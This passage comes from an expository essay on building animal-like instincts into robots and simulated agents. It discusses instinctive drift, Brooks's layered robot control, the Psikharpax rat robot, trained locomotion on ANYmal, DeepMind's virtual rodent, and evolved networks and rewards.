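Instincts can also spoil what an animal has learned. Keller and Marian Breland, who had studied under the psychologist B. F. Skinner, trained animals for shows and advertisements. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) describes how they taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank in return for food. The pigs learned quickly, but after some weeks they began dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along with their snouts and tossing them in the air. A raccoon with a similar task would not let go of its coins and kept rubbing them together, as raccoons do with food. The Brelands called this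 "instinctive drift".

The animals lost food by doing this, and hungrier ones did it more. Reward alone can't easily explain this, because it should have made the pigs faster. Byrnes's model could account for it if the sight of a coin came to activate a Thought Assessor for eating, which then set off the movements that pigs use on food. The Brelands were reporting what went wrong in their business, without control groups, so their account can't rule out other explanations. It does show that adding instincts to a good learner can make it worse at some tasks. A machine meant to replicate a pig's behaviour would have to drop the coins, but one that only had to be as capable as a pig would do better without this instinct.

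### The case against the word "instinct"

Lehrman's 1953 critique went beyond his objection to deprivation experiments. Dhein's *In Defense of Instinct Concepts* identifies two of his arguments as especially influential. First, Lehrman argued that calling a behaviour instinctive discourages scientists from asking how it develops. The label replaces an explanation and wrongly suggests that some behaviours develop without any input from the environment. Second, he argued that the word encourages bad inferences, such as assuming that a behaviour common to a whole species must also be fixed in development.

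Experiments on nest-building in rats partly support Lehrman's critique. Lehrman cited work by Bernard Riess, who raised female rats with nothing to pick up or carry. They ate powdered food, and their droppings fell through the floor. When Riess later gave them nesting material, they scattered it and built no proper nests, which suggested that they had needed practice handling objects. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt repeated the experiment but tested the rats in their home cages, and many built nests. Riess had moved his rats to a strange cage, where even an experienced rat explores before it builds. But Eibl-Eibesfeldt also saw inexperienced rats make the right movements at the wrong time, such as patting down a nest wall that wasn't there yet. Rats seem to make the movements without practice, but practice helps them put the movements in a sensible order.

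Dhein thinks Lehrman's arguments are sound but narrower than people assume. The complaint about development applies only to research on how a behaviour develops. A scientist can study how a toad's brain makes it shoot out its tongue without knowing how the circuit got there. Dhein suggests treating the inferences Lehrman criticised as hypotheses. If a behaviour has one property typical of instincts, it is reasonable to test whether it has others, such as running to completion once triggered.

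Dhein's main example is a 2018 study of desert ants by Wolf and colleagues. The ants measure how far they have walked by counting strides and by sensing how fast the ground moves past their eyes. Wolf and colleagues modelled the two measures as tanks that fill on the way out and drain on the way home. An empty tank triggers a search for the nest. They adapted the design from Lorenz's old model of instinct, in which a kind of energy builds up until something releases it. The tanks in the ant model hold memories, so instinct and learning are parts of one mechanism.

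The example shows that the idea can still be productive, though Dhein accepts that scientists might have progressed faster without it. Dhein also summarises how two older theorists combined instinct with learning. Edward Tolman, who ran rats through mazes, thought that instincts drive learning, while Lorenz thought that animals learn to trigger their instincts. Rats probably do both, since hunger gives them a reason to learn a maze, and a place where a hawk once attacked comes to trigger an innate fear.

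The value of this defence to engineers depends on their method. An engineer who hand-codes a behaviour needs to know how the finished mechanism works, but can ignore how an animal acquires it. Training a module instead requires knowing what the animal's own circuits trained on, a question Lehrman thought the word "instinct" obscured.

### Practice before use

Young animals train partly on activity they generate themselves. In *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow*, Xinxin Ge and colleagues (2021) found that for a short period before a newborn mouse's eyes open, waves of activity tend to sweep across the retina in the direction that the scene will later move when the mouse runs forward. When the researchers disrupted the waves' direction, cells in the superior colliculus developed abnormal responses to the direction of movement.

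The superior colliculus also contains the looming detector, which Byrnes treats as fixed. Ge and colleagues did not test looming, so the detector may develop without the waves. But at least some of the cells around it get their tuning from the waves, which act as a kind of rehearsal.

Newborn rats sleep most of the time, and their legs, tails and whiskers twitch thousands of times a day as they sleep. Mark Blumberg's laboratory at the University of Iowa has found that these twitches send strong signals back to the infant brain, often stronger than those from similar movements while the pup is awake. An isolated twitch is good training data because only one thing moves, so whatever the pup feels next probably came from it.

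Per Petersson and colleagues (2003), in *Spontaneous muscle twitches during sleep guide spinal self-organization*, tested whether a reflex that looks hard-wired once developed depends on what young rats feel when they twitch in their sleep. A rat pulls its tail away from something painful, which requires its spinal cord to connect each patch of skin with the muscles that move that patch away. When the researchers altered what young rats felt as their tails twitched, the reflex changed as a simple learning model had predicted.

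Some instincts may therefore result from early training on data that the body produces for itself. They would still count as instincts here, since a twitching pup isn't practising how to escape from pain. Such training would also save space in a genome too small to list a brain's connections, because the genes would only have to specify a source of activity and a learning rule. It makes Zador's view and Byrnes's harder to distinguish, because a circuit could learn from scratch and still be working before the animal opens its eyes.

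An engineer could copy the method by writing a program that generates crude moving shapes and training a detector on them, which may be much easier than writing the detector by hand. The mice with disrupted waves show that the data would have to be right. It is also unclear how far the method extends, since the experiments concern the tuning of visual cells and a spinal reflex. It is much harder to imagine what internal activity could teach an oldfield mouse to dig an escape tunnel.

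## Robots with hand-programmed instincts

Nobody knows what training data would teach a machine to dig an escape tunnel, so an engineer might try writing the rules directly. Robot builders have done this for simpler instincts since the 1980s. They found single reactions fairly easy to program, but had much more trouble with sets of reactions meant to keep a robot working in an ordinary building.

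### Brooks's layers

Gat (1998) writes in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that in the mid-1980s most AI researchers thought a mobile robot needed separate systems for sensing, planning and execution. The sensing system built a model of the world, which the planner used to decide what to do. A robot built this way can't do anything until all three systems work.

Rodney Brooks of MIT divided the robot's control system by behaviour instead. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), he lists eight levels of competence. Level 0 is avoiding contact with objects, level 1 is wandering, and level 2 is heading for distant places that look reachable. Level 7 is reasoning about how objects behave. The engineer builds and debugs level 0 first and never alters it. Each new layer can read signals from the layers below and override some of them, but the lower layers keep running. If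 a higher layer produces nothing in time, the robot falls back on the lower ones. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because higher layers subsume the roles of lower ones.

His robot had a ring of 12 sonar sensors. At level 0, one module treated every object the sonars detected as pushing the robot away, with a force that fell with the square of the distance. Another module turned the total push into a movement, and a third stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. At level 1, another module chose a new heading about every ten seconds. None of these modules needed more than 16 internal states.

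With only level 0 running, the robot moved to a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doors. It hit nothing in several hours, although Brooks admits that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow.

A useful avoidance reaction can be a very short program, at least when a sensor measures the relevant quantity. Sonar measures distance, but no sensor measures whether something is a predator. Brooks warned that there is often no direct formula for converting sensor readings into the quantities a robot needs. Of the eight levels on his list, levels 0 and 1 worked, level 2 used sonar in place of an unfinished vision module, and the other five were still plans.

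### A small controller that looks for food

Brooks's robot did not look for food, but a simplified version with a food layer shows how one layer overrides another. Suppose the "food" is a charging point with an infrared beacon, and the robot has three layers:

- **Avoid:** each obstacle pushes the robot away with a strength of 1/d², where d is the distance in metres.
- **Wander:** every ten seconds, choose a random direction and pull the robot that way with a strength of 1.
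- **Seek food:** if the battery is below 30% and the beacon is visible, replace Wander's direction with the direction of the beacon.

The robot adds up the pushes and the pull and moves in the resulting direction. While the battery is full, Seek food sends no signal, so the robot wanders. At 29% charge, Seek food starts to suppress Wander, replacing its signal for a few seconds at a time. Wander keeps choosing directions, but they have no effect. If the beacon disappears, Seek food stops sending its signal and the robot wanders again.

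The Avoid behaviour is active the whole time. A box 2 metres away pushes the robot with a strength of 1/4, so it swerves a little. At half a metre the push is 4, which is much stronger than the pull of the food.

If a low wall stands between the robot and the beacon, the robot stops one metre from the wall, where the push is exactly 1 and cancels the pull, and stays there until its battery runs out. Brooks saw his robot get stuck like this when sonar errors gave it a goal behind a wall. It escaped because another module detected that it had been idle for a few seconds and started a search for a new route.

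Adding that module here would cause a new problem. A charging robot is idle, so the module would send it away from the charger. The charger is a solid object, so Avoid would stop the robot a metre short of it. The engineer could switch off Avoid near the charger, but then the robot might run into someone standing there. Each problem is easy to fix once someone has spotted it, but spotting it requires thinking about how one rule affects another.

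### What the hundredth behaviour costs

The number of pairs of behaviours that might conflict grows much faster than the number of behaviours. With n behaviours, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Three behaviours make 3 pairs and ten make 45, while a hundred make:

100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950

Adding one more behaviour to that robot would create another 100 pairs to check. With Brooks's method, the engineer leaves the old layers unchanged but still has to check that a new layer works with them.

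A hundred behaviours make 4,950 pairs, but most of these will never conflict, because the two behaviours use different muscles or never occur in the same situation. Counting pairs leaves out problems that arise only when three behaviours interact, and there are 161,700 sets of three.

An engineer can avoid writing a rule for each pair of behaviours by giving every behaviour a measure of urgency and having a central selector compare them. A robot with 100 behaviours then needs 100 measures, but they must be comparable, so that the selector can rank moderate thirst against slight fear. The basal ganglia, a group of brain structures that includes the striatum, may do this job in vertebrates, and several robot builders have copied them.

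### Psikharpax, the artificial rat

The most ambitious attempt to build a rat in this way was a French project called Psikharpax, after a king of the rats in a tale attributed to Homer. *Le Projet Psikharpax* (Zapata and Meyer, 2005) describes a robot that would "survive" in a somewhat unfamiliar and threatening environment without human help. It would map its surroundings, remember where it had met rewards and punishments, and learn which objects and behaviours satisfied which needs. It would also choose its own goals and change its behaviour when frightened.

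The robot's drives would include feeding, drinking, resting and escaping from predators, and its emotions would include fear, aggression, satisfaction and disgust. The list does not mention burrowing, mating or care of the young. The team was aiming for something closer to a functional equivalent of a rat than a replica, and *The Psikharpax project*, an overview of the work, promises only "some of the capacities" of real rats.

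The planned body had movable eyes, two electronic ears, whiskers on both sides of the snout and sensors for balance. It would run on wheels but be able to grasp things with its forepaws and rear up to see further. The team did not get the funding it requested for this robot. By 2005, the team had implemented all five abilities in simulation and only some of them on other robots.

One of those robots, built from Lego, had to find two resources that stood for food and drink. *A basal ganglia inspired model of action selection* compares two ways of choosing between activities on a robot with this kind of survival task. The simpler way, called winner-takes-all, always picks the most urgent activity. Suppose thirst is at 0.61, hunger is at 0.60, and the water and food are at opposite ends of a room. The robot sets off for the water, but a slight rise in hunger turns it round, and a slight rise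 in thirst turns it back. The other way, modelled on the basal ganglia, avoided this dithering and saved energy, partly because feedback loops helped the robot persist with its current activity. A programmer could get a similar effect by adding 0.1 to the urgency of the current activity.

The Lego robot had no map, so it depended on luck to find what it needed. Another robot could map an unfamiliar laboratory and plan a route. *Integration of navigation and action selection functionalities in a computational model*, by Girard, Filliat and colleagues, combined navigation with action selection in a simulated robot that had an artificial metabolism to maintain. According to Zapata and Meyer, this robot could take a long, safe route to food or a short, dangerous one, depending on how urgently it needed to eat. It could also stop to drink on the way and plan a detour when its usual route was blocked.

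Rats make these sorts of decisions, so this is real progress on arbitration. But the researchers defined the obstacles, food and dangers in the simulator, which presumably made them much easier to recognise than they would be in a building.

A physical prototype half a metre long existed by 2009. CNRS Images (2009) lists movable eyes and ears, 33 pairs of whiskers and sensors for head movement. AFP's *The future of robots is rat-shaped* (2009) reports that the team had dropped the artificial nose because it was too complex in practice. Feeding now meant recharging at power points, and survival in new environments was still a goal. *A biologically inspired meta-control navigation system for the Psikharpax rat robot* describes how researchers later put two navigation strategies on the robot itself. One planned routes between remembered places, the other headed for visible cues, and a third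 program chose between them.

None of these accounts describes the finished robot acting on its own drives in a laboratory. This is partly because the project was short of money, so it is only weak evidence that the instincts were too hard to program. The robot's lack of a nose is stronger evidence, because a rat learns which foods are safe by sniffing other rats, and a programmer can't write that rule for a machine that can't smell.

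### A rat's map on a delivery robot

RatSLAM, a simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) system loosely based on the rat's hippocampus, did work for a long time outside simulation. Michael Milford and Gordon Wyeth developed it in Australia. It represents the robot's position and heading as a patch of activity in a network of artificial cells. The patch moves as the robot moves, but errors accumulate because wheels slip. When the camera picks up a familiar view, the system activates the cells that were active when the robot last saw it, which pulls the estimate back towards the right place.

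Milford and Wyeth's *Persistent Navigation and Mapping using a Biologically Inspired SLAM System* (2010) reports a two-week trial of a robot in a working office. The robot made 1,143 mock deliveries to 11 places and failed once. It travelled more than 40 kilometres in 37 hours of active operation and recharged itself 23 times.

This is a much better record than Psikharpax has, but the task was narrower. The robot only had to choose between exploring, delivering and recharging, and it did not have to recognise predators or judge new foods. RatSLAM also resembles a rat's learning more than its instincts, since the robot learned the layout of the office using a map structure that its designers supplied.

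### Proposals for programmed instincts beside a learner

Some researchers have since proposed adding hand-programmed instincts to a general learner. *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Park, 2021) suggests finding one principle for the neocortex and then engineering the more specialised parts of the brain individually. *Hippocampus-Inspired Cognitive Architecture (HICA) for Operant Conditioning* (Park, Islam et al., 2022) develops this into a design with a learner that predicts what comes next and a set of fixed, hand-programmed modules.

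Their minimum set contains a few reflexes and modules modelled on the basal ganglia, amygdala, reward system and hippocampus. The amygdala module would switch between modes such as fight-or-flight and focused thought, and they say it could be "a simple classifier of current sensory signals". Although the classifier may be simple to describe, someone still has to specify which signals indicate that a wolf is near.

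They also propose a test in which simulated four-legged robots would first learn to collect blue balls and avoid predators. The robots would then have to learn to use something new, such as a lever that gives a reward only when a light is on, in a few trials, say fewer than ten. The researchers report no attempt at this test or any other test of the instinct modules. Their only result is for the learner, which they trained to predict characters in a small body of text, where it did worse than existing methods.

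Simpler combinations have run in simulation. *Hippocampus, Amygdala and Basal Ganglia Based Navigation Control* describes a simulated robot that combines fixed responses for feeding and avoiding collisions with goal-directed navigation. Strannegård, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Evolution and Learning in Computational Ecosystems*, define a reflex as a pattern paired with an action. For example, a simulated fish might move both fins whenever its blue and green sensors are both active. Each animal also has needs, such as energy and water, rated from 0 to 1, and learns which actions keep those values high. The researchers report that their animals learned simple forms of navigation and foraging.

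The reflexes are easy to write because the simulated animal has an on-off sensor for each colour or taste. Like the tax program that reads a customer's state from a labelled field, it never has to work out what its input represents.

### Why a rule can be hard to write

These attempts ran into different kinds of difficulty, and more programming effort would not help equally with all of them.

Sometimes nobody knows the rule behind an instinct. Researchers can describe an oldfield mouse's burrow and how the mouse moves to dig it, but they don't know how the mouse decides when to stop one tunnel and start the next. An engineer could invent a rule that digs a similar burrow in one kind of soil, but it might not work in another.

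Some rules are obvious but hard to program because their triggers are hard to define. To make a robot run from predators, a programmer has to define a predator in terms of pixels or sound. Even the simple rule for when a mouse flees from a looming disc is hard to apply outside the laboratory.

Rules can also conflict even when each one is correct. The food-seeking robot that stops a metre from its charger follows all its rules perfectly, so a better sensor would not help it.

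Training is most promising when nobody knows the rule for a behaviour or can define its trigger. An engineer who can recognise success can reward it without knowing how to achieve it, and a network can learn to detect hawks from labelled pictures. Conflicts between tasks are less straightforward. If a single policy trains on all the tasks at once, an overall reward can teach it which task to put first. A robot that combines separately trained models still needs a way to choose between them.

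### Walking, from design to training

Park and colleagues propose that researchers program instinct modules by hand, but recommend reinforcement learning for reflexes such as walking. Legged robotics has also moved from hand-programming towards learning. In the older approach, engineers write equations for a simplified version of the robot's body, and a program uses them to calculate where each foot should go and how hard it should push. In the newer approach, engineers train a neural network in a physics simulator until it can make a simulated robot walk, then copy it to the real robot.

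Engineers have used both hand-programmed and trained controllers on ANYmal, a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich, which allows a fairly direct comparison. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues report that the robot ran at 1.5 metres per second with a trained policy, compared with its previous record of 1.2. Training took a few hours on an ordinary computer. Another policy learned to get the robot up after a fall, which is very hard to program by hand because the robot can land in so many positions.

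Top speed on flat ground is a narrow measure, and a better hand-designed controller might have closed the gap. Rough ground is a harder test. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, took ANYmal up a Swiss hiking trail that climbs 120 metres. It reached the top in 31 minutes, slightly faster than the 35 minutes suggested on the signs for hikers.

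By 2026, training in simulation had become a standard way to make legged robots walk, and researchers had also used it on a simulated rat body. Engineers still design some controllers by hand. In 2024, Boston Dynamics described a version of its four-legged robot Spot in which a trained policy adjusts the settings of a hand-designed controller.

Engineers also specify a lot by hand when the policy is trained. For the ANYmal robot, Hwangbo and colleagues wrote rewards for matching the commanded speed and penalties for using too much force, letting the feet slip or moving jerkily. They also had to choose what the network could sense, which quantities it controlled, and how much to vary the simulated body so that the policy would work on the real robot. This still took a lot of expert work, but they did not have to write down how to walk.

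ANYmal also needs commands from outside the policy that set where it goes and how fast. This makes it similar to Grill and Norgren's decerebrate rats, which could run and climb but did not start on their own. A trained walking policy could replace the part of a rat's nervous system that controls running, but the robot would still need something to make it run from a hawk and stop at its burrow.

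## Simulated animals with trained control networks

A simulated rat, unlike ANYmal, can have a rat's body, and its designers can compare it with real rats. DeepMind, Google's AI company, and Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard have built two versions. Both learned to move well, but neither has anything like hunger or fear. Other researchers have used simulated evolution to choose what an agent starts with, including its network weights, body and reward.

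### One body and four tasks

*Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated body based on measurements of laboratory rats. The body moves in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and a neural network controls it through 38 degrees of freedom. The network receives 64-by-64-pixel images from a camera on the head. It also senses joint angles and speeds, which way is up, how the body is moving and whether the paws are touching anything.

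The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a single network on four tasks, each with its own reward:

- **Jumping gaps:** the rodent runs along a corridor with gaps in the floor, and earns reward for travelling at a set speed.
- **Foraging:** it collects blue balls in a maze, and each ball earns a reward.
- **Escape:** it climbs out of a hilly bowl, and the reward grows with its distance from the centre.
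- **Timed taps:** it touches a ball with a forepaw and must touch it again 800 milliseconds later, give or take 100. Both touches earn rewards, and a badly timed second touch leads to a time-out.

The last task is adapted from the lever task that Kawai and colleagues gave to real rats. No signal told the network which task it was in, so it had to identify the task from the camera picture. Escape was the hardest to learn alongside the others, so the researchers trained a separate network on escape alone and used it to guide the shared one.

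The finished network could do all four tasks. It ran, jumped, climbed, reared and spun, although the rewards specified none of these movements. Its movements differed in detail from a real rat's, but it took the same number of strides per second when galloping. Presumably this is because stride rate depends heavily on body size and weight. If so, some of what looks like inherited skill may result from having the right body.

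The network's two main parts were the core, which learned to estimate future reward, and the policy, which chose the movements. Activity in the core mostly changed over one to ten seconds and differed between tasks. Activity in the policy changed within a second and was often similar when the rodent made the same movement in different tasks. When the researchers silenced 64 units in the last layer of the policy, the rodent could no longer properly perform the spinning jump it used to reach the ball. When they silenced units in the core, the rodent still jumped but sometimes missed the ball.

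This resembles an animal whose lower circuits contain programs for movements while other circuits direct them. But the researchers designed the two parts and trained them for different purposes, so the result doesn't show that such a division appears by itself. They treat it mainly as a check that neuroscientists' methods can recover a known structure.

### Copying real rats

None of those four tasks rewarded the first virtual rodent for grooming. The second version got its movements from real animals. For *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues recorded 607 hours of video and brain activity from rats moving freely, one at a time, in a round arena one metre across. Cheerios hung from strings to encourage the rats to move. Six cameras filmed each rat, and software located 23 points on its body 50 times a second.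 Electrodes recorded from the motor cortex in three rats and from the part of the striatum involved in movement in three others.

The researchers then trained networks to make the simulated body copy the recorded movements. At each step, a network received the current state of the simulated body and the real rat's poses over about the next tenth of a second. It had to produce forces at the joints that would move the simulated body through the same poses. Engineers call this calculation inverse dynamics. It is difficult because the same force has different effects depending on the body's posture, speed and what it is touching.

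The reward had five terms. One of them depended on d, the horizontal distance between the simulated body's centre of mass and the real rat's:

r = exp(−100 × d²)

The reward had five terms. One depended on the distance between the simulated body and the recording. If distances are in metres, this term was 0.99 for an error of 1 cm and 0.37 for an error of 10 cm. Three others compared joint speeds, the positions of the extremities and the direction of the body with the recording. The fifth penalised the use of force. When the simulated body strayed too far from the recording, the program reset it to the real rat's pose.

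Training used 842 clips of five seconds each, or about 70 minutes of movement. It typically took two or three days, with 4,000 simulation processes running in parallel. The networks could then imitate movements from the rest of the 607 hours, so they had not just memorised the clips.

Next, the researchers tested what best predicted the firing of each neuron in the real rats. Some of their statistical models used features of the rat's movement, such as joint angles, speeds and forces, and others used activity inside the artificial network as it imitated the same moments. In both brain regions, the network's activity predicted firing better for most of the neurons they could classify. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) later reported, in *Author Correction*, a bug that had excluded many usable neurons. Fixing it raised the number of neurons from 1,249 to 2,654 in the striatum and from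 843 to 1,177 in the motor cortex. The conclusions stayed the same, and the effects were similar in size.

The networks that imitated rats best also had the most rat-like activity. Across networks, how well they imitated the rats accounted for 44% to 63% of the variation in how closely their activity resembled the rats', depending on the brain region and the measure of imitation. When the researchers analysed each rat separately, the range fell to 18% to 39%. Changing the weight of the simulated body, or just of its head, often worsened both the imitation and the match with real neurons. Networks trained to predict the next pose, or the result of a movement, also matched the neurons less well.

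Aldarondo and colleagues conclude that both regions may help to calculate inverse dynamics. That is reasonable, but the network only had to predict neural activity better than the alternatives did, and it could do so while still predicting it poorly. The rats in Kawai's experiment also kept their lever routines after losing the motor cortex, so activity there could resemble a controller's even during a movement that the rat could make without that region.

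The imitation itself is the more useful result for someone trying to build instincts. Rats groom without being taught, and a network learned to make the same movements without anyone writing rules for them. But it could do so only because a recording of a real rat continually supplied the next tenth of a second of movement, so the decision to groom came from the rat.

### Later versions

The imitation method originally needed a large computing cluster. *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a free version that runs on a single graphics processor. The simulated rat had a median error of about 7 mm, less than 5% of the length of an adult rat. In tests on 22 full three-hour sessions, about 83% of its attempts lasted at least two minutes before it strayed far enough to need a reset, although it had trained on only five-second clips.

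The same software worked for a fruit fly, a stick insect, a worm and a mouse's arm. The worm and the mouse arm had simulated muscles, which take much more effort to build because many of their properties are hard to measure. *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics* applies the method to reaching in mice.

Zhang and colleagues also kept the part of the network that produces movements and trained a new policy to steer it, so that the rodent would either move at a chosen speed or get out of a bowl. The rodent no longer needs a recording to follow, which partly addresses the imitating network's limitation. But people still chose the speed and decided that leaving the bowl was good.

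### What the virtual rodent never has to want

The virtual rodent gets the same reward for each ball in the maze, however many it has already collected. A hungry rat values food more than a full one does, but the virtual rodent has no quantity that could serve as hunger. It also has no predators, mate or young. Its designers left out smell, hearing and whiskers.

The simulated rodent also never chooses between goals. In the first version, the surroundings determine the task, and the rodent never meets a ball and a reason to flee at the same time. In the imitation version, the real rat has already made all the choices. Neither version therefore has to solve the arbitration problem that Psikharpax's builders worked on for years.

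Recording more hours in the same arena would not fill these gaps. Each rat was alone on a plastic cutting board, so it could not dig a burrow, mate or carry a pup. The researchers did not need these behaviors to study the control of movement, but their absence means that the virtual rodent is evidence about only a small part of a rat's behavior.

### Evolving a starting point

A newborn animal has a brain, a body and a set of innate rewards, and researchers have tried evolving each of these in simulation. In the experiments on brains, simulated agents inherit some of their network's starting weights. Feng, Wang and colleagues did this in *Genes in Intelligent Agents* (2023) with a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross rough ground. Its reward rose with its speed towards a finishing line and fell when it used large actions. The robot sensed only its own body, so it couldn't see the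 obstacles.

Each generation had 50 robots, and each robot trained for 50 attempts on one of four kinds of terrain. The researchers then put the robots into random groups of three and picked the best in each group. Parts of the winners' networks went into a pool, and robots in the next generation inherited parts from it. The rest of each new network started at random. The researchers call the inherited parts "learngenes".

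After 100 generations, the most useful layers to inherit were the last two of the network's six. Before any training of their own, newborn robots with these layers moved slowly but fairly directly towards the finish, while newborns with random weights thrashed about. The robots with inherited layers also reached the same rewards at least 100 attempts sooner than those with random weights on the four familiar terrains, and did better than them on four new ones. On simulated dunes, their reward at birth was higher than any the robots with random weights achieved during training.

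Feng and colleagues compared this with ordinary pretraining, in which one robot trains on all four terrains and passes on its whole network. The pretrained robots started well on new terrain but later fell behind, and on two of the four new terrains ended up worse than robots trained from scratch. This fits Karpathy's suspicion that a pretrained network's knowledge can hold it back.

The choice of layers is almost the opposite of what worked for Shuvaev and colleagues with photographs, where the early layers transferred best. A likely reason is that the last layers of a walking network control the same legs on any ground, whereas picture categories change with the task. Which part of a network should be innate may therefore depend on what stays constant during the agent's life.

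Feng's method, like Shuvaev's, copies learned weights into the next generation. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, instead gave offspring slightly altered copies of the weights their parent had before learning. They let each network learn, then used its performance to decide whether it could reproduce. Networks that learned well had more offspring but did not pass on what they had learned.

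One task was to learn the attributes of items in nested categories, such as birds and fish among the animals. An ordinary network needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data, while a newborn network needed 148 after 4,000 generations of selection. However, the newborns' performance before training did not improve over those generations. In a second experiment, networks had to keep a pole balanced on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks balanced it for about 5 steps, no better than untrained ones, but their choices of left or right agreed more often than chance with those of networks that had mastered the task.

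So evolution can produce a talent for learning something without producing an instinct for doing it. This differs from Baldwin's account, in which learned behaviour gradually becomes innate. The likely reason is that selection depended only on how these networks performed after learning, so a bad start did not count against them. A deer mouse that digs badly for its first month may not survive to improve. Simulated evolution will probably produce instincts only if selection penalises early mistakes.

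Bodies can evolve too. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021), Agrim Gupta, Silvio Savarese and colleagues evolved simulated creatures with different arrangements of limbs. Offspring inherited a parent's body with small changes, but their control networks started from random weights. Within about ten generations, creatures needed roughly half as much training as their ancestors to reach the same performance. Since the networks inherited nothing, this gain came entirely from bodies that were easier to learn to control. Bodies that had evolved on difficult terrain also learned new tasks better than those that had evolved on flat ground.

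### Evolving the reward

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked a question closer to Byrnes's theory. Each agent had a fitness score, which measured how well it did over its lifetime, and a separate reward, which it learned from. The researchers tried thousands of rewards and kept those that led to the highest fitness after learning.

In one experiment, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one place and water in another. Its fitness counted only the time it was not hungry, but it couldn't eat while it was thirsty. The best reward functions also penalized thirst, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Agents trained with these reward functions did better than agents rewarded only for fitness, because they did not have to discover by trial and error that drinking would later allow them to eat.

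Another experiment had boxes that sometimes contained food. In one version, no food appeared in closed boxes until halfway through the agent's life. The best reward functions still gave a small reward for opening boxes from the beginning, so agents practised before the skill was useful, which looks a little like play.

The worlds were very simple, and the researchers specified the states that a reward could refer to, so thirst was already a labelled quantity. Even so, the experiments show how a search could find a useful drive that no one had thought to include. They also give a reason for animals to have many innate rewards instead of a single one for survival. An animal can fail to survive only once, so it would learn very little from a survival reward alone.

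### Practice on simpler tasks

A useful starting point can come from training instead of evolution. In *Compositional pretraining improves computational efficiency and matches animal behaviour on complex tasks* (2025), David Hocker, Christine Constantinople and Cristina Savin gave networks relevant practice before training them on a task that rats had already done. A sound signals how much water is on offer, and the rat can wait an unpredictable time for it or give up and start a new trial. For long stretches, most offers are large or most are small, and the rat gets no signal when this changes. Rats give up on a medium offer sooner when larger ones have been common, which makes sense because by waiting they miss the chance of a larger one.

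Networks trained directly on the task struggled to learn it and didn't reproduce important parts of rats' behavior. The researchers therefore first trained other networks on what they call a kindergarten curriculum, a set of simpler tasks that exercised abilities the full task requires, such as remembering and working out a hidden state from a series of clues. These networks learned the full task better and behaved more like rats, including in how they used the recent history of offers to work out what kind of stretch they were in. More conventional kinds of pretraining did not achieve this.

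This complicates any comparison between a rat and an untrained network. An adult laboratory rat has spent months waiting, remembering and choosing, so its advantage may come from instincts, this earlier practice or both. The source hardly matters to an engineer if a few simple tasks can supply the same advantage. But Hocker and colleagues chose their simple tasks by analysing what the final task required. Designing a curriculum would be much harder for an animal whose future tasks are unknown.

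### What each source costs

These experiments suggest that a learned substitute for an instinct can come from recordings of animals, simulated evolution or rewards written by people. The three require quite different resources.

Recordings take animals, equipment and time. The 70 minutes of clips that trained the virtual rodent came from hundreds of hours of filming, with individual rats in the arena every day for 28 to 63 days. People also labeled about 1,000 frames by hand to train the tracking software, and checked the clips by eye. After that, an engineer has a wide range of movements without having to describe any of them.

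However, a recording shows what an animal did but often not why. To train a module to flee, an engineer would need recordings of both the threat and the response. The experiments in which mice saw expanding discs produced such data, which might be enough to train a simple module. But that module would learn to respond to discs on a screen, and nobody has hundreds of hours of recordings of hawks attacking wild rats. Behaviours that matter only once in a lifetime are the hardest to record and may be among the most important for survival.

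Simulated evolution needs no animals but uses a great deal of computing. In Feng's experiment, the total was:

50 robots × 50 attempts × 100 generations = 250,000 attempts

The inherited layers saved each new robot at least 100 attempts. If they saved exactly 100, it would take 2,500 new robots to make up for the attempts used to evolve the layers, and an engineer who needed 2,500 similar robots could train one fully and copy it. Evolution makes more sense when the robots will face different conditions, or when nobody knows what the innate part should be. Singh's experiments were valuable because they found that thirst should be unpleasant, the kind of fact a person might overlook in a more complicated world.

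Writing a reward is the method that takes the least work when success is easy to measure. The timed taps need little more than a clock and a contact sensor. But each task needs its own reward, and a reward that works alone may interfere with another. Defining success for "keep the nest in good repair" or "be suitably cautious with a stranger" may be nearly as hard as writing the behaviour itself.

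### Where hand-coding comes back

All three methods still depend on choices people make by hand. For the virtual rodent, Aldarondo and colleagues had to choose mainly clips of the rat moving, because otherwise the network tended to learn to stand still. They increased the range of the ankle and toe joints to help the body rear. They also chose the five reward terms, the weight of each term, how sharply each fell as error increased, and how far the body could stray before a reset.

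Simulated evolution still requires people to make design choices. Feng and colleagues wrote the reward for moving forward, selected terrains of similar difficulty and adjusted the scores so that robots on different terrains could compete fairly. Their newborn robots used only 7% as much control effort as robots with random weights, partly because the researchers had included a penalty for large actions in the reward formula. Singh and his colleagues let a search choose the reward, but they still had to define fitness.

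Training is still useful for movement, because people have to specify far less than the network learns. The virtual rodent's reward and reset rule contain about a dozen chosen numbers, while the sizes of its layers imply more than two million weights, which nobody could have written by hand.

Training would save less work for instincts that depend on a complicated world. Suppose an engineer wants to train a simulated rat to escape from hawks and writes a simple reward, 1 for each day it survives. Someone must still program how the hawks look against different skies, how they hunt and how often they miss. If every hawk is a dark shape that grows steadily, the rat will learn to flee from such shapes, a rule the engineer could have written directly. If attacks are too common, the rat may learn never to leave the burrow.

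Byrnes's hypothetical reaction, which helps in 500 kinds of situation and does harm in 499, has the same problem. The training would have to include most of those 999 kinds of situation in realistic proportions. Animals encountered them naturally as they evolved, but an engineer has to find them in recordings, build them in a simulator or let a robot encounter them in the real world.

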